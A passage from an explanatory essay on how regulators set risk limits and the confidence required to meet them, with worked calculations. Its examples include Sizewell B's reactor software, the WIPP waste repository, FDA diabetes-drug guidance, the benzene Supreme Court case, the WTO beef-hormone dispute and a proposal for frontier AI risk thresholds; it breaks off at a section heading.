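In the three-factor example, the stacked estimate is about 31 times the average risk if σ is 1 for each factor. If σ is 3.29, the stacked estimate equals the average risk, even though it is still at the 99.8th percentile.

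The best test is to compare predictions from animal studies with the number of cancers in people. Finkel reports that researchers could do this for only about two dozen substances. One group found that conservative methods agreed fairly well with the human data on average, which counts against the claim that the methods always exaggerate. But the estimates could still be much too high for some substances and much too low for others, so the finding doesn't answer Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint about misordered priorities.

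Both sides want analysts to report a range of estimates and how likely each one is to be right. Nichols and Zeckhauser would then have policy makers use the average risk, while Finkel wants them to choose openly how cautious to be. He cites an analysis of the solvent methylene chloride. The EPA divided its estimate of the solvent's potency by 9, although keeping the estimate at the 95th percentile might have required multiplying it by 1.5.

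The National Research Council's *Standards for Risk Assessment* (2007) quotes the council's 1994 warning against averaging fundamentally different predictions without considering what decision each would lead to. If one model predicts that a chemical is harmless and another that it is deadly, the average describes a moderately dangerous chemical that neither model predicts.

The council also describes how NASA deliberately reports a single cautious exposure limit for each chemical on a spacecraft, because its engineers asked for one target to design for. NASA sets each limit at a level it believes will protect astronauts, and explains how it derived the limit and what remains uncertain. It doesn't report a central estimate or a range, so readers can't tell from the limit alone how much of the protection comes from a low risk tolerance and how much from a demanding standard of proof.

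## How have regulators set both parameters in practice?

The regulators of a British reactor, an American nuclear waste repository and new diabetes drugs made more of their reasoning public than NASA does for its exposure limits. An outsider can see what limit they set, how much confidence they required, and which of the two they relaxed when the evidence fell short.

### Sizewell B

Software shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, if something goes wrong. Four sets of equipment run identical copies of the program, so the system can survive a broken component in one set, but a mistake in the program affects all four. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate judged in 1991 that a developer who met every part of a demanding special procedure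 could claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for such software. The inspectorate thought nobody could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques of the time.

Engineers call such a ceiling a claim limit. It restricts what a developer may claim, however good the system is. The inspectorate wrote the limit as a failure probability but set it because the available evidence was weak, so it is a standard of proof expressed in units of risk.

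The original requirement for the Sizewell software was 1 in 10,000, which was at the ceiling. When experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, the people responsible reexamined the safety case for the whole plant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sizewell B also has a second, simpler protection system built from hardware. Bishop and colleagues report that the plant's safety case would still hold if the software met a requirement of only 1 in 1,000, partly because assessors could make a stronger claim for the hardware.

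Suppose the limit for both systems failing together is once in 10 million demands, and the systems fail independently. The plant can meet that limit if the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands and the hardware at most once in 1,000, or the other way round. The real argument was more complicated, because the hardware system performs fewer functions.

The regulator accepted the software at 1 in 1,000, based on evidence such as the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. It had therefore relaxed the limit for the software by a factor of ten, while the safety case for the plant remained valid.

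Nobody seems to have set the required level of confidence, before or after the change. Bishop and colleagues found it unclear how confident the regulator needed to be, how confident the assessor was in 1 in 1,000, or how far the evidence fell short of supporting 1 in 10,000. It was also unclear whether "sufficiently confident" meant that analysts could treat 1 in 1,000 as true. If they did, they ignored the remaining doubt, and under the worst-case bound a 1% doubt could raise the average risk to about 1 in 91.

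This gap led to a dispute over whether the software needed more testing. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software was good enough for the 1 in 1,000 claim. Others wanted to test it on many simulated demands that represented real operation. They wanted more confidence in the same failure rate, not evidence for a lower one. Littlewood and colleagues found "no objective basis (or principle)" for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

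The failure-free test formula would have required 4,603 clean tests for 99% statistical confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Engineers carried out statistical testing only after the regulator had licensed the reactor. Bishop and colleagues report that the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. The results were reassuring about the software, but they couldn't show how much confidence the regulator should have required before licensing the reactor.

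The inspectorate looked for a margin instead of requiring a level of confidence. It expected the developer to aim for a lower failure rate than the plant needed, so that the plant would still be safe if the demonstration was too optimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar habit among safety assessors, who treat a system as one safety level below what the evidence suggests. They suspect that one level isn't enough when the evidence is mainly that the developer complied with a standard.

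Littlewood and colleagues observe that developers readily adopt cheap safety measures but argue against expensive ones, and that regulators don't compromise on the minimum. Cost pressure therefore falls on the margin by which a system exceeds that minimum. If that margin is also the allowance for doubt, an expensive demonstration puts pressure on the standard of proof first, and the margin can shrink without anyone deciding to accept less confidence.

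### As confident as reasonably practicable

*Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a government document for the nuclear industry, explains that British law requires companies to reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes.

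From 1995, a study group chaired by Littlewood examined the lessons of Sizewell B. The group distinguished the work needed to make a system dependable from the work needed to demonstrate that it is. ALARP, as then understood, covered only the first. Assessors judged how much evidence was needed, and developers could negotiate the amount with the regulator.

The proposed companion principle was ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom took part, call it a recommendation of the group, but Bishop and colleagues say only that somebody suggested it during the discussions. In its milder published recommendation, the group asked for guidance defining an "adequate" safety case, to justify how much effort to spend on building confidence.

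ACARP would matter most when doubt about a claimed failure rate is much larger than the rate itself. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and has money for one improvement. It could redesign the system to fail ten times less often, leaving the doubt at 1%, or study the existing system and cut the doubt to 0.1%.

| Improvement | Claimed failure rate | Doubt | Worst-case average risk |
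|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 1 in 99 |
| Redesign | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 1 in 100 |
| Study | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 909 |

A company trying only to lower the failure rate would choose the redesign, which barely changes the worst case. Under ACARP, it would focus on the study.

The principle would be hard to apply to most evidence about software. Littlewood and colleagues say that regulators already struggled to apply ALARP to software, because nobody could say how much a programming technique improves reliability. Testing is an exception, because engineers can calculate how many tests they need to support a claim and estimate what those tests will cost.

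ACARP also sets no minimum level of confidence. If good evidence were very expensive, a developer could argue that 60% confidence was all it could reasonably achieve. A regulator would need to add a minimum confidence for the system to operate at all, which would be an ordinary confidence requirement.

British nuclear regulators did not formally adopt ACARP, but they took up much of its substance. Bishop and colleagues report that the safety principles reissued in 2006 explicitly require independent "confidence-building". ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for nuclear inspectors, divides the case for software into two "legs". One is evidence that the developer produced the system well, and the other is independent checking of the finished product. A stronger leg may justify asking for less from the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent checkers find many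 errors, the company must correct them and look for similar errors elsewhere.

The current version, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), contains figures for both parameters. It treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Unless the context indicates otherwise, inspectors should read a failure probability as a conservative estimate, defined as one with 95–99% confidence. Companies should also justify their confidence in a system and explain why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. This is close to ACARP, but it applies to only one kind of technology.

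The guide also sets a default that puts the burden of proof on the company. Until the company has made a strong enough case, it generally can't claim that a computer-based system fails less often than about three times in ten demands, which gives unproven software almost no credit.

Under the guide, ONR wants companies to rely mainly on qualitative evidence about design and development, with statistical testing in support where appropriate. Inspectors can therefore use the 95–99% confidence level to interpret a failure probability, but a company that relies on qualitative evidence still has no formula for showing that it has reached that level.

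ONR also accepts that companies typically use best estimates when they calculate the risk of a whole plant. A best estimate can be much lower than a figure claimed with high confidence. A system that passes 46,050 tests without failing supports a claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, or about 1.5 in 100,000 at 50% confidence. If every failure rate was considered equally likely before testing, the average failure rate after those tests is about 2.2 in 100,000. Using the 50% figure as a best estimate would understate that average by about a third, and using the 99% figure would overstate it more than fourfold.

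A developer is less likely to mix the two kinds of figure if it argues for them separately. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network of safety engineers, recommends a "risk argument" about the system and a "confidence argument" about why anyone should believe the risk argument. For example, the claim that a part can withstand a certain force belongs in the first, and the competence of the people who tested it belongs in the second. When doubt remains, the developer can collect more evidence, change the design, restrict how people use the system or add an independent line of argument. SCSC gives the example of adding a hardware backup to software that nobody can adequately verify, much like the arrangement that allowed a weaker claim at Sizewell B.

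### Confidence in IEC 61508

In IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, every safety level has its own range of failure probabilities. The required confidence depends on which part of a system an engineer is assessing, and some parts have no confidence requirement.

For some hardware data, the standard requires 70% confidence. For existing software with a suitable operating record, the advisory annex in the 2010 edition gives the number of tests needed for 95% and 99% confidence. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 would take 1,204 failure-free tests at 70% confidence, 2,995 at 95% and 4,603 at 99%. One component could therefore need almost four times as much evidence as another to meet the same limit.

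The annex doesn't solve the problem for newly written software, which has no operating record. For such software, the 2000 edition called for more extensive evidence at higher safety levels. But an engineer could follow every technique recommended for a level and still not know whether to be 70% or 99% sure that the software had reached it.

Engineers often fill the gap by using the safety level for both parameters. Bloomfield and colleagues found that people use the levels to express confidence as well as failure probability, and seem to expect stronger proof at the higher ones. Stronger proof may be sensible where a fault would do more harm. But a downgrade from one level to the next could then mean either that the system probably fails more often or that the assessor is less sure how often it fails. A designer needs to know which, because the first calls for a better system and the second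 may call for a better study.

The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56 dealt with confidence more directly. According to Bishop and colleagues, its 1996 version recommended supporting a claim with two different lines of argument, but gave no guidance on how much confidence this would add. The 2007 version explained how to interpret high, medium and low confidence, though only in words.

### Ten thousand years at a waste repository

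The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work deep in a bed of salt. The Department of Energy runs it, and the Environmental Protection Agency decides whether it complies with the disposal rules. Those rules limit the total release of radioactive material over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding that limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times the limit must be below 1 in 1,000.

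A release ten times larger therefore has to be 100 times less likely. If regulators cared only about expected releases, ten times less likely would be enough, so the rule reflects regulators' extra aversion to large releases. This aversion changes the risk limit but not the standard of proof.

The general standard of proof is a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet both limits, with no percentage attached. According to the rule, nobody can prove what will happen over 10,000 years in the way they could for a shorter period.

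There is a percentage elsewhere. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Results of performance assessments*, requires "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean of a set of curves meets the limits. This sounds like 95% confidence that the repository is safe enough, but it means something much narrower, as the calculation shows. EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 34* (2006) describes how DOE produces the curves:

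1. A computer draws a value for each uncertain feature of the repository from a range of plausible values.
2. It keeps those values fixed and simulates 10,000 possible futures, including some in which people disturb the repository.
3. It records how often the releases exceed each size, which gives one curve.
4. It repeats the process with new values until it has 300 curves, and then averages them.

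Each curve describes chance in the world, given one set of assumptions about the site. The differences between the curves reflect gaps in knowledge. EPA applies its limits to the average risk by testing the mean curve, and doesn't require 95% of the curves to meet the limits.

The 95% requirement exists because DOE can simulate only some of the possible combinations of values. A different random sample would give a slightly different mean. The confidence interval shows how far the sample mean might lie from the mean of all the curves the model could produce. DOE could narrow the interval by running more simulations, without learning anything new about salt, water or radioactive waste. More simulations would not correct a model that left out an important way for waste to escape.

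The next table shows the difference in EPA's own results. It gives the release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, as a multiple of the release limit. The rule allows up to 10 times the limit.

| Analysis | Mean | 95% confidence interval | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the 1998 certification | 0.38 | 0.28–0.44 | 0.39 |
| DOE's 2004 application | 0.51 | 0.28–0.55 | 0.86 |
| Rerun that EPA required | 0.60 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.81 |

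EPA found that, in the 2004 application, DOE had used the wrong input files for two of its three sets of curves, omitted one release calculation and run only half of the simulations needed for another. After DOE corrected the errors and changed several parameters, the mean was 0.60, above the top of the earlier 95% interval. The interval was sound in principle, but it could account only for sampling error, not for wrong files or changed assumptions.

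The rule also requires DOE to generate enough curves that the highest has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the 99th percentile of all possible curves. For independent draws, the failure-free test formula with a limit of 1 in 100 gives a minimum of 299 curves. EPA accepted an analysis that gave 298, which falls short of 95% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and DOE ran 300. This requirement also concerns how thoroughly DOE samples the model.

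Doubt about the model would matter much more for the limit on larger releases. The rule allows a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding the release limit, and in the rerun the average chance is below 1 in 1,000. The repository would therefore still comply even if there were a 9% chance that the model is badly wrong and the limit were certain to be exceeded in that case. For releases more than ten times the limit, the rule allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, the chance of such a release in that case must be below 2%, because 5% of 2% is already 1 in 1,000.

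EPA addresses doubt about the model by reviewing it rather than by calculating a probability that it is wrong. The model has about 1,700 parameters, most of them constants, and the rerun varied only 56. EPA's reviewers checked the computer codes, the chemistry and the evidence for the ranges of values. Whether that review is enough depends on the "reasonable expectation" standard, which has no numerical threshold.

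A companion rule on radiation doses in the Code of Federal Regulations applies 95% statistical confidence to both the mean and the median of the estimates. The median is less sensitive to a few very high estimates, but DOE can't ignore them because the mean has to pass as well.

When EPA found the errors at WIPP, it kept both parameters, the limits and the 95% requirement, and made DOE repeat the calculation. It could be firm because even the corrected mean was about 17 times below the limit on large releases. The case doesn't show what EPA would have done if the repository had been close to the limit and the remaining doubt had been about the geology.

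### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to consider that delaying a drug can also harm patients. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled the results of 42 trials and linked rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, to 43% higher odds of a heart attack. At the time, the FDA mainly required drug companies to show that a diabetes drug lowered blood sugar, and their trials were usually too small and short to reveal a moderate increase in heart risk.

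In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance on how to rule out such an increase. Companies were to count events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, and calculate a risk ratio, which compares the rate of these events among people taking the drug with the rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.3 means a 30% higher rate. The FDA's decision depended partly on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio:

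| Upper end of the interval before approval | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company needed more safety data, usually from a large trial |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to show afterwards that the upper end was below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally didn't need another heart trial after approval |

Passing the test didn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still weighed the drug's benefits against all its risks. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8.

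The FDA required the same confidence at both stages. An ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so a drug whose true ratio is exactly at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of passing. The FDA therefore required 97.5% statistical confidence that the ratio was below the limit.

The difference between the stages is in the limit, and it has a large effect on the size of the trial. If a trial has two equal groups and records *D* events in total, the upper end of the interval is roughly

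estimated ratio × exp(1.96 × 2/√*D*)

For a drug that really has no effect on heart risk to have a 90% chance of passing, the trial needs about

*D* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *L*)²

where *L* is the limit. This comes to 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the company needs about 6,100 patient-years of data before approval, compared with about 30,600 for the stricter limit. The two-stage rule let patients have a drug after about a fifth of the evidence that the FDA eventually wanted.

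The price was a higher chance of approving a harmful drug for a time. With trials of these sizes, the chances of passing each stage are:

| True risk ratio | Passes the 1.8 limit with 122 events | Passes the 1.3 limit with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | about 0.01% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | almost never |

A drug that raises heart risk by 30% has a good chance of reaching the market but a very small chance of passing the later trial. Suppose 100,000 people take it for the four years that trial runs, and 2% of them would have had an event each year anyway. The drug would cause about 2,400 extra events before the results arrived. Whether early access is worth this harm depends on the drug's other benefits and on the share of drugs at this stage that are harmful.

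The FDA could have described the same bargain as a temporary cut in the required confidence. A drug that barely passes the first stage with 122 events has an estimated ratio of about 1.26. If the company began with no view about the ratio, it can then be 97.5% confident that the true ratio is below 1.8, but only about 56% confident that it is below 1.3. For a trial of that size, approving a drug at 1.8 with the usual confidence is equivalent to approving it at 1.3 with about 56% confidence. The FDA kept the usual 95% interval, so the relaxation appeared in the limit.

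The guidance's strict limit and its requirement for convincing evidence applied only to the harms that companies had to count. Saxagliptin easily passed the later limit in a trial of about 16,500 people published in 2013, with an estimated ratio of 1.00 and an interval whose upper end was 1.12. But people taking it were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure, which was not part of the main measure.

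In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a different approach in a draft. None of the companies' trials under the old guidance had found an increase in events such as heart attacks and strokes, and some had found a decrease. The draft has no fixed limit for the risk ratio. Instead, the FDA recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on a new drug in late-stage trials, including at least 1,500 people who have taken it for a year and 500 who have taken it for two. The FDA also asks companies to include enough older people and people with heart or kidney disease.

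The draft therefore specifies an amount of evidence instead of a risk limit and a required confidence. The size of the risk increase that this evidence can rule out depends on how often the patients have heart problems. Suppose a company also collects 4,000 patient-years from a comparison group. If 1.5% of patients have an event each year, the trials will record about 120 events. If the drug has no effect on heart risk, they will then have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of about 1.8. At half that event rate, the ratio they have a 90% chance of ruling out rises to about 2.3.

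## Can a strict risk tolerance excuse weak evidence in law?

People who object to a safety rule can ask a court whether the regulator had enough evidence to make it. If the evidence is weak, the regulator may reply that it tolerates so little risk that it doesn't need much evidence.

This reply has some logic, because a regulator that tolerates no risk can win with hardly any evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof. If the regulator bears the burden, it has to show that the risk is above the limit, which gets easier as the limit gets lower. At a limit of zero, it can simply assume that every dose does some harm. If the company bears the burden, it cannot prove that it meets a limit of zero, because no amount of data can show that a risk is exactly zero.

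### Benzene

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an argument of this kind in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The case concerned benzene, an industrial chemical found in petrol. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates hazards at work, had lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Under the new limit, employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and around $200 million on first-year running costs, and about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

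Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia in people exposed to far more than 10 ppm, such as Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 ppm. The Court called the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best". Only one study suggested a higher risk of leukaemia at such low levels. In that study, Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when it would have expected 0.2. The three workers who died had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm.

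Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one in 870 such studies. But the researchers did not think the study proved that benzene was responsible, because the three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens, and no workers exposed to much more benzene had died of leukaemia. The result was therefore statistically strong but left plenty of doubt about the cause.

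OSHA justified the new limit with a general policy, not with this study. The policy treated any carcinogen as dangerous at every dose unless someone demonstrated a safe level. An OSHA official said in testimony quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court that without such a demonstration "we will assume that none exists". OSHA then set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

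### "Significant" and "more likely than not"

Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the rule, but no opinion explaining why had a majority. In the plurality opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens made two separate demands of OSHA, one about risk tolerance and one about the standard of proof.

The first was that OSHA could act only against a "significant" risk. The government argued that the law required OSHA to remove even tiny risks of serious harm if industry could afford the expense. Stevens replied that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car unsafe. This ruled out a risk tolerance of zero. He left it to OSHA to decide what counted as significant, and said the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket".

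He did give two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well consider the risk significant".

The first example gives the risk from one drink and the second gives the risk from regular exposure, so the apparent millionfold difference overstates the gap. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks, for a total risk of about 1 in 7,800. That is about one-eighth of the risk in the second example.

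The second demand, on the standard of proof, was that OSHA show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. OSHA had wanted industry to prove that a safe level existed, "apparently beyond a shadow of a doubt", as Stevens put it. The plurality moved the burden of proof from industry to OSHA, but required only that OSHA be just over 50% confident.

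Four justices agreed that the risk must be significant, but only three joined the part of the opinion about proof, which also contained the illustrations. The fourth, Justice Lewis Powell, thought OSHA could rely on expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable estimate of the risk. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought Congress had set no risk tolerance and had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide, without guidance, "where on the continuum of relative safety" to draw the line.

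OSHA might have been able to meet the first demand with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that cutting the limit to 1 ppm would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is an average risk of about 1 in 2,000 per worker, half the risk in Stevens's second example. Stevens accepted that OSHA might have considered two deaths every six years significant, but the agency had never said so. It had dismissed the estimate and chosen the most protective limit it thought feasible.

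### Why cautious assumptions were still allowed

In the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, Stevens denied that OSHA would now have to wait for workers to die before acting. The law let it use the "best available evidence", and he thought courts should allow some leeway where science was unsettled. OSHA was therefore "free to use conservative assumptions in interpreting the data" and could err towards protecting workers too much, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions.

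This permission relaxes the standard of proof but doesn't change the risk tolerance. Suppose OSHA treats a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000 as significant. It thinks there is a 30% chance that benzene has no safe level, and a 70% chance that 10 ppm is harmless. The next table shows what happens for three possible sizes of the risk:

| Risk at 10 ppm if no level is safe | Average risk | More likely than not to be significant? | Significant if OSHA assumes no level is safe? |
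|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 500 | 0.6 in 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 in 1,000 | No | No |

In the first two rows, OSHA is only 30% sure that the risk is significant, so it can't show that a significant risk is more likely than not. But if reputable scientists believe that no level is safe, OSHA can adopt their assumption, which puts the risk above 1 in 1,000. This in effect lowers the confidence OSHA needs from just over 50% to 30%, while the limit stays at 1 in 1,000. In the third row, the assumption doesn't help because the risk is insignificant even if the assumption is true.

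In the real case, OSHA also assumed that every dose does some harm, but it never judged how large the resulting risk would be. That assumption is compatible with all three rows.

The first row also shows why a regulator might need this freedom. The average risk there is three times the limit, yet a strict "more likely than not" test would stop OSHA from acting. In the second row, the average risk is below the limit, so the assumption makes OSHA more cautious than it would be if it went by the average.

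The plurality didn't say how unlikely an assumption could be before OSHA had to abandon it. An agency that stacks several cautious assumptions, as Nichols and Zeckhauser complained the EPA did, could therefore find a risk "significant" when the true risk is almost certainly lower.

Stevens also suggested that OSHA could correct mistakes by requiring air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to levels below the limit, and by lowering the limit if the results showed that its assumptions had been too optimistic.

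### The dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall and the three justices who joined his dissent disagreed with the plurality on almost every point, according to a legal casebook on H2O, a platform for free teaching materials. Marshall objected that the law did not require OSHA to find a "significant" risk, and that the plurality had added this requirement to suit its own view of good policy. He also argued that when scientists can't measure a risk, the plurality's test makes workers bear the consequences of that uncertainty, although Congress had passed the law to protect them.

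Conservative assumptions answer part of this objection, because they let OSHA act on a risk it thinks is less likely than not. But OSHA still needs some basis for judging how large the risk would be under those assumptions. It had said the benzene data were too poor to show how the number of leukaemia cases changed with the dose. If that was true and no expert could offer a rough estimate, workers would have stayed exposed to 10 ppm until someone produced better data. Powell shared this worry, which is why he would have accepted expert opinion without a numerical estimate. He still voted against OSHA, partly because it hadn't properly explained why the benefits justified the costs.

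The plurality left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the following year, in a case about cotton dust, that it didn't. So once OSHA has shown that a risk is significant, it can require as much protection as is feasible. According to the H2O casebook, OSHA tried to follow the plurality's approach to risk and proof in all its later rules.

### Hormones in beef

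An international dispute over beef raised a similar issue. Under the SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on food safety and animal and plant health, each country chooses its own "level of protection", meaning how much risk it will accept. This level can be stricter than international standards. Countries normally have to base their restrictions on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 allows provisional restrictions "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient".

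The European Communities (EC), as the European Union was known at the WTO, had banned meat from cattle given growth hormones. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the ban broke the treaty because the EC hadn't based it on a proper risk assessment. The National Agricultural Law Center reports that the United States and Canada won permission to retaliate in July 1999 and imposed duties on some European goods. The EC meanwhile collected the results of 17 scientific studies. In 2003 a new EC directive permanently banned meat produced with one hormone, oestradiol-17β, and provisionally banned meat produced with five others. The EC complained when the United States and Canada kept their duties.

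The EC said it accepted "no risk from exposure to unnecessary additional residues" of the hormones. JECFA, an international committee of experts, had already assessed the risks of all six. The EC argued that the evidence JECFA had used might be enough for other countries but not for one that wanted so much protection.

The WTO panel that first heard the case disagreed. It reasoned that how much risk a country will accept has no effect on whether a risk exists or how large it is. It concluded that the question of whether there is enough evidence to assess a risk "must be disconnected from the intended level of protection".

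The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) reversed this part of the panel's decision. It held that a stricter level of protection "may have some bearing on the scope or method of the risk assessment". A strict country may need research that the international experts never had to consider. Even the United States and Canada had accepted at the hearing that a country's level of protection could have some influence on how an assessment is framed.

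A simple calculation supports the correction. Suppose 3,000 people eat treated beef and none of them develops the illness. By the formula for failure-free tests, this gives 95% statistical confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which may be all that a country with that limit needs. But a risk of 1 in 100,000 would also produce no cases 97% of the time, so a country with that limit would need a study of about 300,000 people to reach 95% confidence. The panel was right that the size of the risk doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance, but the amount and type of evidence needed can.

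No study could be large enough to satisfy a country that accepts no risk. If a strict tolerance alone justified a provisional ban, such a country could ban anything and never lift the ban. The WTO Appellate Body guarded against this by adding that a country's level of protection "does not pre-determine the outcome". Deciding whether there is enough evidence must remain "a rigorous and objective process", and existing evidence isn't insufficient just because scientists could do more research.

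### When enough evidence stops being enough

The panel had also said that, where international standards exist, the old evidence could become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new findings challenged the "fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". The WTO Appellate Body thought this came close to demanding a scientific revolution. In its view, new evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows "a sufficiently objective assessment of risk".

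A 1994 study used a test for oestradiol that was 100 times more sensitive than older ones, and found that children who had not reached puberty had much less of the hormone than scientists had thought. Oestradiol residues in meat could therefore matter more for these children. If a serving adds 1% to the amount a boy's body was thought to produce, and his body produces only a tenth of that amount, the serving adds 10%.

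The panel gave the study little weight because nobody had validated the new test and because the study covered only oestradiol, not the five hormones under the provisional ban. One of the panel's experts, Alan Boobis, accepted that boys' oestradiol levels were probably lower than previously thought, though not as low as the study had found. The WTO Appellate Body said the panel should have explored whether the finding mattered for the other five hormones, but it did not decide that the evidence was insufficient.

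A country that relies on Article 5.7 still has to meet four conditions:

1. The evidence is too weak for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The available information gives some sign of a possible risk, and the restriction is rationally related to it.
3. The country tries to obtain the missing information.
4. It reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

The first condition creates an odd burden. Vecchione argues in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* that WTO law has required governments to produce legal evidence that scientific evidence is lacking, and sees the 2008 ruling as the first opportunity to address the problem. The ruling does make the task more manageable, because the EC had to identify specific gaps, such as uncertainty about children's hormone levels, and explain why they prevented an objective assessment, but didn't have to show that previous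 research was fundamentally wrong.

The WTO Appellate Body never decided whether the EC had done this. It found that the panel had also treated the EC unfairly by consulting Boobis and another expert, and that the facts were too disputed to settle on appeal. It therefore did not rule on whether the provisional ban was lawful.

### What a cautious regulator can do under each ruling

| | Benzene plurality | WTO Appellate Body |
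|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The agency decides what is significant, but can't insist on zero risk | Each country decides, and can be stricter than international standards |
| What the regulator must show | The risk is more likely than not to be significant | There are signs of a possible risk, and specific gaps prevent a full assessment |
| Room for caution | Conservative assumptions with reputable scientific support | Provisional restrictions based on a qualified and respected view |
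| Afterwards | The agency may monitor exposure and adjust the limit | The country must seek better evidence and review the restriction |

The WTO column applies to provisional restrictions. For a permanent restriction, a country needs a risk assessment, though it can rely on a minority scientific view if the source is qualified and respected. Both rulings therefore let a regulator act on a view that most scientists reject, and neither sets a minimum probability that the view is correct.

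Each regulator would probably have fared differently under the other's ruling. Under the WTO approach, OSHA could have cited the Dow study as a sign of possible harm, and the missing data on dose and leukaemia as the gap in the evidence. That might have justified a provisional limit of 1 ppm while OSHA studied workers exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm. The EC would have had more trouble under the benzene test. Its scientific committee had said the available data did not allow a quantitative estimate of the hormones' risk, so the EC would have had to persuade judges that the risk was significant without one. Powell might have accepted expert opinion instead, but the three justices who set the "more likely than not" standard didn't say whether they would.

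## What goes wrong when an AI proposal sets a risk limit but no confidence?

The benzene plurality told OSHA how sure it had to be, but left the agency to decide how large a risk was significant. Some AI proposals instead set a numerical limit on risk without saying how sure anyone must be that a system meets it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies, and ideally regulators, decide in advance how likely and how severe a harm they will accept from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It calls these limits risk thresholds and applies them to *estimated* risk. In one example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. The paper recommends stating such increases in absolute terms, so this would be an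 extra chance of 1 in 10,000.

No experiment could check a limit like that directly. Suppose 1% of attempts to make a weapon succeed without AI, and the AI system does not change that rate. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the system adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the rate, researchers would need to observe about 5.4 million attempts with the system and as many without it. The estimate therefore has to come from models and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues consider less reliable than data on past incidents.

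For this reason, Koessler and colleagues don't want the limit alone to settle decisions. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They also want companies to use the limit to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. The limit could carry more weight if estimates became more reliable. Koessler and colleagues don't say how reliable the estimates would have to be, which is a question about the standard of proof.

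They do deal with uncertainty, by lowering the limit. A regulator that worries more about missing a hazard than about raising a false alarm should set a stricter limit, which creates a "margin of safety". The margin should be larger for grave or irreversible harms. In Rudner's argument, the costs of the two mistakes determined the required confidence, but here they change the limit.

### Why a lower limit may not help

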